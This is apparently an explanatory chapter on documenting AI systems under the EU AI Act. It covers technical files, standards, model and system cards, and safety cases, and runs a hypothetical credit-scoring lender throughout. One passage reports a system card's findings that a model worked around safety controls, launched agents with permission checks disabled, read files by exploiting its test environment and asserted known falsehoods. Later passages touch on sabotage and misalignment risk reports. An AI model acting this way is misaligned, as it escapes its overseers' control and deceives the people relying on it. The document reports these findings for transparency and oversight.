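They let the lender explain its decision with evidence from the time, but they don't settle the case in its favor. The applicant's lawyer can still ask why the lender accepted 11% for older borrowers when the figure for younger ones was 9%.

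### Risk management, quality management and monitoring

Much of the file comes from processes that should continue as long as the system is in use. Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. If the lender's February test shows a gap of two percentage points, that result is useful evidence if the lender decided in January that a gap of more than three points was unacceptable, but proves very little if it chose the threshold after seeing the result. The file should therefore include the dates of both the threshold and the test.

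Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing and data handling, and clear responsibilities for managers and staff. These procedures help show that a good test report reflects the company's normal practice. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet most of this duty by complying with those rules, but they must still meet the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

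Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, including data from deployers. The lender would therefore need refusal figures from the small banks as well as its own, and its contracts should give it a way to get them. It should then update the risk assessment to reflect what it learns. If the banks' September figures showed a growing age gap and the risk assessment still had its February wording in November, an investigator could see from the dates that the lender had not updated it in response.

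The technical file includes a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance on the plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' reasons for the amendments, describes the template as voluntary and says companies should be able to tailor their monitoring. Providers of stand-alone systems could have only three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

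### Who may inspect the file

The file is not public, but the lender's financial supervisor can demand it. Some systems must also be assessed before release by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. For credit-scoring systems, the provider checks its own compliance instead. It's quite possible that nobody outside the lender will read the file until something goes wrong.

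The 2026 amendments clarified how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get the documentation. These bodies ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass them on without undue delay. An equality body investigating the 62-year-old's complaint could see the accuracy figures for older borrowers. The applicant has no such right and would need disclosure in a lawsuit to see them.

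Deployers normally receive the instructions for use but not the whole file. One of the small banks would be entitled to more if it modified the model so substantially that it became the provider of the new version. The Act, as now published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the original provider to give the bank enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing. A provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, but that would probably not help the lender, whose model is already high-risk.

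The amendments also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It now has exclusive authority over many AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they use. It also supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search engines. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that there are exceptions for some sectors, including financial institutions. The lender would therefore still answer to its own supervisor.

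For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the same general powers as a national supervisor. The amendments specify that it can:

- copy records and seal rooms or files during an inspection
- ask staff to explain documents and record their answers
- order the company to give access to its AI system and explain it
- order the company to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance
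- appoint outside experts and auditors
- impose fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

The regulator can also send a simple request for information, which the company may decline to answer. If the company does answer, it can be fined for incorrect or misleading information. An executive who replies from memory risks making an error that checking the technical file could have prevented.

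### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act gives no figure for a credit-scoring model. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to turn such requirements into more specific steps. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary.

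So far only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI appears to apply: EN 18286, on quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced its publication in July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first for high-risk AI.

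The new standard creates no presumption that a model is accurate or that its training data is suitable. The standard on risk management was still a draft open for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no such presumption either, because that standard has no harmonised status under the Act. For now, most of point 7 would therefore consist of the lender's own account of how it met the requirements.

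On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A company that relies on a standard may have to defend what the standard says, which will be harder if the public cannot tell who influenced it.

Even with a complete set of standards, the presumption would cover only compliance with the AI Act, so it would not settle a product liability claim over the ambulance software.

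### The dates and exemptions in the 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. It set two new dates for the main duties on high-risk systems, including the technical file:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls
- **2 August 2028** for AI that is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product.

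Machinery will follow a separate route. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them mainly because the standards and many national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed tying their start to the availability of standards and other compliance tools, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are late, unless legislators change the law again.

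Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, after which they must comply in full. The exemption covers a type and model of system rather than individual copies. If the lender supplies its model to one bank before 2 December 2027, it can supply the same design to other banks afterwards without meeting the new duties. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. That deadline would apply to the ambulance software if the ambulance service is public.

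It is unclear how long the exemption would last for a model that changes every few months, because the amendment does not define a significant change in design. Retraining the same model on newer loans might not count, while adding new inputs or switching to another type of model probably would. To claim the exemption, the lender would have to prove when it first released the system and what it had changed since, so it would need good records under point 6 even before it needed a technical file.

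Small and medium-sized companies could already provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way, and the amendments extended this option to small mid-caps. These have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that chooses this option must use a form that the Commission has to create, and notified bodies must accept it.

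Every provider may adapt its quality management system to its size, as long as it maintains the required level of protection. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies may also simplify certain elements of the system, but small mid-caps may not. A shorter form may satisfy a notified body, but the amendments do not require a court to accept a vague entry as proof that a small lender tested its model properly.

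### The separate file for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as large language models, have their own documentation rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these have applied since 2 August 2025, but models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments did not postpone them. The AI Office has been able to fine model providers since August 2026. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

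Two annexes set out what a model provider must document. Annex XI lists the information that the AI Office and national authorities can request. It covers the model's intended tasks, architecture and size, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and where the training data came from and how it was selected. It also covers the provider's methods for detecting biases in that data, the computing power used for training, and energy consumption. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must add details of their evaluations and any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail.

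Annex XII is for companies that build products on the model. It is shorter and mainly covers the model's capabilities, permitted uses, technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both annexes unless the model poses systemic risk.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, combines the two annexes in a single Model Documentation Form. The form shows whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. A separate chapter of the code covers the safety of the most capable models. Model providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

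If the ambulance software contained a language model, the software company could use the Annex XII information for the part of point 2 that covers pre-trained models. AESIA would also expect the company to explain why it chose that model and whether the model's supplier had prepared it for high-risk uses. But Annex XII does not require the supplier to test how the model ranks calls about chest pain, so the software company would have to do that itself.

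A company can ask its suppliers for more help in its contracts. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement with most suppliers of AI models and components, covering the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. If the agreement covers only the standard form, then after an accident the company may be unable to explain a change in the underlying model.

### The complaint about paperwork

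Companies complain that the Act produces too much paperwork. In their reasons for the 2026 amendments, legislators acknowledged that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", but they attributed this to the late arrival of standards and national authorities and left Annex IV unchanged.

A more serious complaint is that compliance staff will write the file for inspectors and include little about how the system behaves. AESIA's guide partly supports this complaint. Annex IV requires the provider's name, but AESIA also asks for the roles and qualifications of the people who developed the system. The guide proposes two kinds of architecture diagram and refers to an explanatory video about human oversight. The lender could produce all of this without measuring how often its model refuses pensioners.

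AESIA says the file should be "a verifiable record of the actions, measures, metrics, and decisions taken". It advises providers to plan the file from the design stage, make someone responsible for changes, and match each version of the documents to a version of the system. AESIA's description is convincing for entries that lead to something an outsider can check, such as a signed test report or a saved data set, but much less so for general statements, which a company can easily copy from one file to the next.

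One of AESIA's examples shows how a careful change record can still omit important evidence. The provider of a system that helps employers choose staff for promotion rewrites parts of the software because two large customers want it to run faster. The change record includes the date and version, the customers' request, the new software libraries and every revised section of the file. The provider also adds a test of processing time. The example does not mention comparing the system's assessments of employees before and after the change, although AESIA asks for before-and-after test results elsewhere in the guide. An employee passed over for promotion after the update would care far more about that comparison than about speed.

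An inspector might catch such an omission, but for most stand-alone systems no outsider has to review the file before release. The lender could get some of the same benefit by asking a colleague from another team to find the evidence for the 11% figure in the file. If the colleague has to ask the person who wrote the entry, a supervisor will have to as well.

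## Model cards, datasheets and system cards compared with the technical file

The technical file is confidential, so when an AI system fails in public, reporters and customers usually start with what the company has already published, often a model card or, from a large AI laboratory, a system card. Researchers designed model cards for developers and users years before the AI Act existed, and a company that relies on its card won't have enough information to answer a regulator.

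### The proposals from 2018 and 2019

A single accuracy figure can hide a model's failures with particular groups. To expose them, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a short document, called a model card, with each trained model. The card would give separate test results for people of different ages, sexes or skin types, for example, and for combinations such as older women. It would also describe the model's intended uses and how the developers tested it. The paper's two sample cards covered a model that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments.

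*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections of a model card: basic details of the model, its intended use, factors that may affect its performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), Mitchell and colleagues wanted the card to fit on a page or two.

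Timnit Gebru, who also worked on model cards, proposed datasheets for datasets with other colleagues in 2018. They took the name from the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet contains answers to questions about a data set's purpose, contents, processing, distribution, maintenance and impact, according to *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025). The answers about contents would help the lender most, because they would show how few pensioners were in its training data. Annex IV of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, calls for data requirements "in terms of datasheets" but does not require the 2018 format.

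Arnold and colleagues at IBM published FactSheets in 2019. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, which may contain several models, and is based on the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue for other products. It includes more on provenance, safety and security than a model card does.

Hupont and colleagues compared six widely used documentation methods with a draft of the AI Act and found that FactSheets matched it most closely. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) reports that model cards and an OECD classification framework came next. Most of the methods handled data well but lacked technical information about AI systems. A later comparison of 36 methods found a similar gap in how they described the whole system and the context in which people use it.

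### The system cards that laboratories publish

System cards are much longer, and their contents vary widely between laboratories. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data and architecture, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and misuse. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on how the model behaved as a system.

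A more recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, which runs to more than 200 pages. The two products share one model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos is for vetted customers. The card covers the model's capabilities, catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and the model's own welfare.

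Many of the results are unflattering. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It was also more willing to assert something it knew to be false when its instructions asked for this and it judged the harm to be low. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls or launching other agents with permission checks disabled. An outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files elsewhere, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. These results are strong evidence of what the company knew on 1 September.

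The card contains much less information about training data. One paragraph covers where the data came from, and most of it describes how Anthropic's web crawler behaves. Anthropic names the broad types (public web pages, public and private data sets, and data generated by other models) but no individual data set. An Annex IV file would need far more detail.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also used outside evaluators, whose input it says contributes to its launch decisions. The table of contents has headings for the reasoning behind several risk judgments but none for who approved the release.

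A reader also has to check which version of the model each result comes from. Most results come from the finished model, but the experts who tested its knowledge of biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier version without the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic discloses this, and the choice is sensible because refusals would have hidden the model's knowledge. Anthropic also reports the experts' individual ratings, which show disagreement that an average would have hidden. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero out of four.

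The September system card was current for ten weeks. Anthropic released the next version on 9 November with a new system card (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the new card keeps much the same order, so a reader can compare the two section by section. A company that built a product on the September model should keep its own copy of the September card, since that is the one it relied on.

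### The five documents side by side

The last column of the table covers the documentation for general-purpose models under Annexes XI and XII of the AI Act. The first three columns describe usual practice, and individual documents vary.

| | Model card | Datasheet | System card | Technical file (Annex IV) | General-purpose model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader** | Developers and users, often the public | People choosing or using a data set | The public, researchers, customers | Authorities, and a notified body if one is involved | AI Office and national authorities; a shorter version for companies building on the model |
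| **Legal force** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary format, though California requires some of the contents from developers of frontier models | Mandatory for high-risk systems | Mandatory, with an exemption for many open-source models |
| **Timing** | At release | When the data set is released | At each major release | Before release, then kept up to date | Kept up to date |
| **Signature** | None, but contact details | None | None required | Signed test reports and declaration of conformity | None required |
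| **Data provenance** | Short section | Main subject | Often brief | Detailed | Origin and selection |
| **Design rationale** | Reasons for the metrics and groups | Reasons for creating the data set | Mainly reasons for risk judgments | Choices, reasons, assumptions and trade-offs | Main choices and reasons |
| **Results by group** | Central to the original proposal | Who is in the data, but no model results | Some bias tests | Required for the intended groups | Not specifically required |
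| **Known risks** | Ethical considerations and caveats | Limits of the data | Extensive, especially on misuse | Health, safety, rights and discrimination | Test details for the most capable models |
| **Change history** | Usually the current version only | Maintenance plan | Sometimes a changelog | Required | No history required |
| **Monitoring** | Rare | Updates to the data | Some findings from use inside the company | Plan and methods required | Not in the annexes |

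One document related to the general-purpose model file is public. Article 53 requires the provider to publish a summary of its training data, using the AI Office's template. It also requires the provider to adopt a copyright policy. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) point out in *Studying AI Act Mentions* that open-source providers must do both even if they are exempt from the two annexes.

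For high-risk systems, the Act's nearest equivalent to a model card is the instructions for use that deployers receive. Article 13 requires these instructions to cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. A good model card would supply much of the text.

### What the lender's card would leave out

Suppose the lender had published a two-page model card in February with the refusal rates from its technical file. Among borrowers who repaid, these were 9% for those aged 60 or under and 11% for those over 60. Suppose the card also repeated the file's caveats and limited the model's use to personal loans. It would be more candid than most published cards.

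A model card would still leave out why the lender built the model this way. The technical file records that the lender accepted more defaults so that pensions would count as income, which is probably the lender's best evidence that it took older borrowers seriously. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to justify their choice of metrics and groups, but a model card has no section for designs the team rejected.

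The card also would not identify the credit committee that accepted the extra losses. A model card lists responsible parties and how to contact them, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). That helps a customer with a question, but the contact may have had no say in the release.

The missing test logs would matter most to a suspicious reader. Suppose the team had also compared borrowers above and below 70 and found that the model would have refused 19% of those over 70 who repaid. The published figure of 11% for everyone over 60 would be accurate, but nobody could discover the worst result from the card. A complete set of signed test reports would show it, and an expert could use the logs to recalculate both figures from individual loans.

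Finally, a model card covers the model and usually little of the application around it. The model produces a score, and each bank decides which scores to refuse. If the lender refuses applicants below 600 and one of the small banks refuses those below 640, the small bank will turn down more people, perhaps including a much larger share of pensioners, so the card's 11% does not apply to it. The model card could also omit June's mislabelled pensions, because that fault was in the data feed.

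For an injured person or a rejected applicant, the application built on the model often matters more than the model itself. A provider that documents only its model can therefore have accurate records and still be unable to explain the decision that caused the complaint.

### How complete published cards are

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024), the largest early study of model cards, analysed 32,111 of them from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. According to a summary by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, fewer than half of the models had a card, and developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact. The study also found that having a card had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives developers some commercial reason to write one.

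Cards have since become more common. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected data on every public repository created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026 and found a card for 66% of about three million models. They checked only that the file existed, so an empty file would count.

They then searched about 4.2 million cards, including those for data sets and demonstration apps, for references to the AI Act. Two people read the matches and removed false hits, which left 1,394 cards, or 0.033%. About four in five of these contained short statements that the owner complied or that somebody else was responsible. They seldom explained how the owner complied, and a regulator gains very little from a statement of compliance that doesn't lead to evidence. The search could not find cards that meet a requirement without naming the Act, so the figure measures awareness better than compliance.

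Documentation for data sets may be worse. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study by Kapitsaki that compared 11,682 cards for popular data sets with the Act's rules on data governance. Only 3.47% of the cards described the source data, and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

Mamirov and colleagues rated 100 model cards from Hugging Face on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% mentioned safety tests and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially, and only around 20% covered how to interpret the model's outputs. Across their full sample, they found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. A customer comparing two models might therefore wrongly conclude that one card omits a topic when it only uses an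 unexpected heading.

Mamirov and colleagues had language models search for public documentation of 50 models and score it. The leading laboratories reached about 80% "compliance", while most other providers fell below 60%. The scoring framework draws on Annex IV of the AI Act, but the scores don't measure compliance with the Act. The framework gives 20 of its 100 points to critical risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and child safety, and only three to fairness and bias tests. A credit-scoring model could therefore get a low score because its provider never tested it for weapons risks. The framework also has no item for signed test reports or for the reasons behind design choices.

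Companies have also become less transparent, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 items of public information. They used reports from seven of the companies and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not submit one. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

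Part of that fall reflects new indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release. They published plenty of test results, but none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a reader can't rule out that a model scored well because the questions were in its training data. The index measures only what companies make public, so a company with a low score might still have excellent internal records.

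Test results are also hard to check because few people repeat the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) assembled published scores for 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and 98.2% of them had results from only one party. About 94% of entries omitted the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Every entry for a test of AI agents lacked the test's plan and limits. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. A company that quotes a benchmark score in its defence should expect the other side to rerun the test and get a different number, and will need the original settings to explain the difference.

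### A published card as a warning and as a misleading statement

A public card can prove that a company gave a warning, and when. If the lender's card limits its model to personal loans, a small bank that used the model for mortgages would struggle to argue that nobody had told it about the limit. A refused mortgage applicant can also use the card as evidence against the bank, by asking why the bank ignored the limit.

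The warning is a much weaker defense against a claim by the applicant, who did not choose the model and has probably never heard of it. American courts also generally do not accept a warning as a substitute for a safer design that was reasonably available.

Some developers use their cards to shift responsibility to users. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found cards with notices to users in the EU that their use of the model is subject to the AI Act. Users do have their own duties, but such a notice does not remove the provider's. The EU's product liability directive also prevents a manufacturer from contracting out of its liability to an injured person.

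Another owner denied that the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, because the training had used less computing power than a threshold in the Act. That threshold comes from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act's definition of these models. A model outside the definition can also still be part of a high-risk system. An opponent can easily disprove a published legal conclusion like this.

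Inaccurate test results in a model card are more dangerous, because the FTC can treat a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove intent. A model card is not exactly an advertisement, but that distinction is hard to maintain when a company uses the card's figures to promote its product.

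California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act lets developers of the most capable models publish required information in a model card or system card. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. To rely on that exception, a developer would want the test reports behind each statement and proof that those reports existed when it published the card.

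A card can also become misleading without anyone editing it. Suppose the lender's second update raised the refusal rate for over-60s who repaid to 16%, and a test in September showed this, but the February card, which gives 11%, was still online in November. If the card is headed only "our credit model", readers will take 11% as the current figure, which the lender has known for two months to be wrong. If the heading gives the version number and test date, the figure remains true of the old model, but the lender should still have published the new figure.

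Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, shows a better way to handle corrections. Anthropic published the card on 9 June and added a dated list of changes two days later. It corrected the product name on several charts and the setting beside one benchmark result. It had also changed how one group of safeguards worked, so it rewrote the description throughout the card, but kept some context about the original safeguards and marked where it applied. A lawyer for someone with a complaint about how the model behaved on 10 June would know to ask for the first version. If Anthropic had replaced the document without listing the changes, an honest correction could have looked like concealment.

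### Attempts to join cards and technical files

Golpayegani and colleagues, some of whom worked at the European Commission's research centre, designed AI Cards to summarise the information that the Act would require. Each card covers one use of an AI system, so the lender would need separate cards for personal loans and mortgages even if both used the same model. The card gives an overview of the technology, the context of use, the risks and compliance, and has a machine-readable version that software can search and update. The paper's worked example is a system for supervising students during exams.

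An AI Card leaves out sensitive details, so the lender could give one to the small banks without revealing how its model works. For the same reason, it can guide a reader to the technical file but cannot replace it. Golpayegani and colleagues also based their analysis on drafts of the Act, so a company using the design would have to check it against the final text and the 2026 amendments.

Lucaj and colleagues, who include staff of Volkswagen and Zalando, tried to cover the full file with TechOps, a project that has separate templates for data, models and applications. The application document refers to the documents for its models and data sets, so each team describes its own work only once. The small bank's cut-off of 640 would go in the application document, where someone investigating a refusal would look for it. Each saved version should stay unchanged so that an investigator can see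 what the system was like on a given date.

Lucaj and colleagues revised the templates after feedback from engineers, lawyers and managers. They tested the templates on a data set of skin tones, a model that finds human outlines in photos and a system for monitoring safety on construction sites. They believe the revised templates are sufficient to certify compliance with the Act. The structure is sensible, but a completed template does not create a presumption of conformity, and the examples do not show how well the documents would withstand a hostile expert's scrutiny.

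Other designs cover only part of the technical file. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) follows the Act's requirements closely but documents only the model, not the rest of the system. Software architecture documents usually explain how components fit together, but *RAD-AI* (2026) found that two common frameworks for them had no place for data governance, training methods or human oversight. With the paper's proposed additions, the frameworks covered nine of ten categories of information from Annex IV, by the study's own assessment. A company with good architecture documents and good model cards may therefore already have more of its technical file than it thinks.

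The lender should take its public card directly from the file, whichever template it chooses. The 11% figure, the version and the date would then come from the signed test report, and the lender would issue a new card after each new report. Mamirov and colleagues recommend publishing documentation in machine-readable form, which would make this easier and let customers detect changes automatically.

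Automation can also make weak records look better than they are. *PASTA* (2026) describes Compliance Cards, a format designed by Marino and colleagues in which a rules-based program uses the information entered about an AI system to predict whether the system complies with the Act. If the lender enters that it compares refusals by age every month, the program can check that this answer satisfies a rule, but someone still has to check the reports to confirm that the comparisons were made every month.

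## Safety cases and risk reports

The lender's technical file records that its model would have refused 11% of the over-60s who repaid their loans, compared with 9% of younger borrowers. A supervisor could check both figures and still not know why the lender thought the model was fit to release. A safety case sets out that reasoning in a structured argument backed by evidence. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the offshore oil industry have written safety cases for decades, and the developers of the most capable AI models have recently begun to write something similar.

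### The parts of a safety case

The claim is the conclusion the company wants readers to accept. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why, together, they support it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a signed test report. The assumptions are what the authors take as true without proving it. The scope is the version, users and conditions to which the conclusion applies.

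A technical file can contain the same evidence, but a safety case also commits the company to each step of reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion, so a critic can point to the step that fails. The AI Act does not require a safety case, but the lender has to do the reasoning anyway because it must judge the remaining risk.

Here is a short case that the lender might have written in February, with the likely attacks.

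| Part | The lender's entry | An opponent's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3.0 does not put applicants over 60 at an unacceptable disadvantage. | The lender decided for itself what "unacceptable" means. |
| Argument | In January the credit committee set a limit of three percentage points on the gap in refusals among borrowers who repaid. The measured gap is two points. Monthly checks will catch any growth. | The committee gave no reason for choosing three points rather than one. |
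| Evidence | A signed test report gives refusal rates of 9% and 11%. The second figure is based on 1,900 people. | The sample is too small, and there is no separate figure for people over 70. |
| Assumptions | Future applicants resemble past borrowers. The data supplier labels pensions as income. | Past borrowers exclude everyone the lender refused. In June a new supplier labelled some pensions as transfers. |
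| Scope | Personal loans, with a cut-off score of 600. | One of the small banks refuses everyone below 640. |

The attack on the sample could do a lot of damage, because anyone with the test report can make it. For a refusal rate of 11% among 1,900 older borrowers, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 1,900), or about 1.4 percentage points. Even if the figure for younger borrowers were exact, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 points. The gap is probably under the lender's limit, but the test does not rule out a gap above it. To rule that out with the same result, the lender would have needed about 3,800 older borrowers, twice as many as it tested. It could also have stated the uncertainty in the claim itself, which would have been easy in February and would make the claim much easier to defend in November.

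The safety case's scope protects the lender from some criticism but also limits how much the case can help. The case covers the version that refused the 62-year-old in March, but not the updated version in use when the newspaper story appeared.

### A safety case that missed the danger

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

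Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel on the Nimrod had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The safety case had covered a fire in that part of the aircraft and rated the risk as tolerable. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed over its work. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

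The review suggests some questions to ask about any company's safety case:

- Could the authors have concluded that the system was unsafe? This is doubtful if the lender had already announced the release date.
- Did they resolve each hazard or give it to a named person? BAE often just recommended further work.
- Did people who use the system contribute? Loan officers may know that pensioners' income data is often incomplete.
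- Did the independent reviewer read the evidence?
- Did anyone reopen the case after a warning? A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004.
- Can the executive who accepts the risk understand the document? Haddon-Cave wanted much shorter cases and proposed calling them "risk cases", to discourage authors from assuming the answer.

A clean record is some evidence of safety. If a system runs *n* times without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so 30,000 safe flights suggest a rate below one in 10,000. But this holds only if conditions stay the same, and the Nimrod's changed in the 1980s, when the RAF added air-to-air refuelling.

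AI reviewers also use a system's record in use as evidence. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR (2026) agreed, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable extra support, but a few weeks of use provide little evidence about rare failures or about what a more capable successor might do.

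### What the largest AI developers must write and publish

Three sets of rules now require or encourage the largest developers to explain why they consider their models safe enough, but none applies to a company like the lender.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the AI Office has had power to impose fines since August 2026 |
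| **Who has the main duties** | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Largely the same companies | Companies that sign the code and provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| **What they write** | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, a report on each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use for a state agency | A framework and model reports similar to California's | A framework, and a report on each model that justifies its release |
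| **What the public sees** | The framework and model reports, with redactions | The framework and model reports, with redactions | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

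California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the compute and revenue thresholds and requires the framework to explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, as the technology site TensorFeed notes. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer could therefore comply fully and still have no defence to a claim about ordinary harm to one person.

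New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments dropped the ban and moved the act much closer to California's.

The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety case. The developer must explain in the model report why it considers the risks acceptable and what safety margin remains. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. This description is especially useful after an accident, because an investigator can check whether any of those conditions had occurred and what the company did about it. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The code also requires independent outside evaluation in many cases, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. Reporting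 incidents by a deadline is a separate duty.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, dated August 2026, contains one of the most detailed published arguments of this kind. In the section on misalignment (a model pursuing unintended goals), Anthropic argues for eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known problems. It then lists the argument's limits. A critic can therefore dispute one claim without rejecting the whole report.

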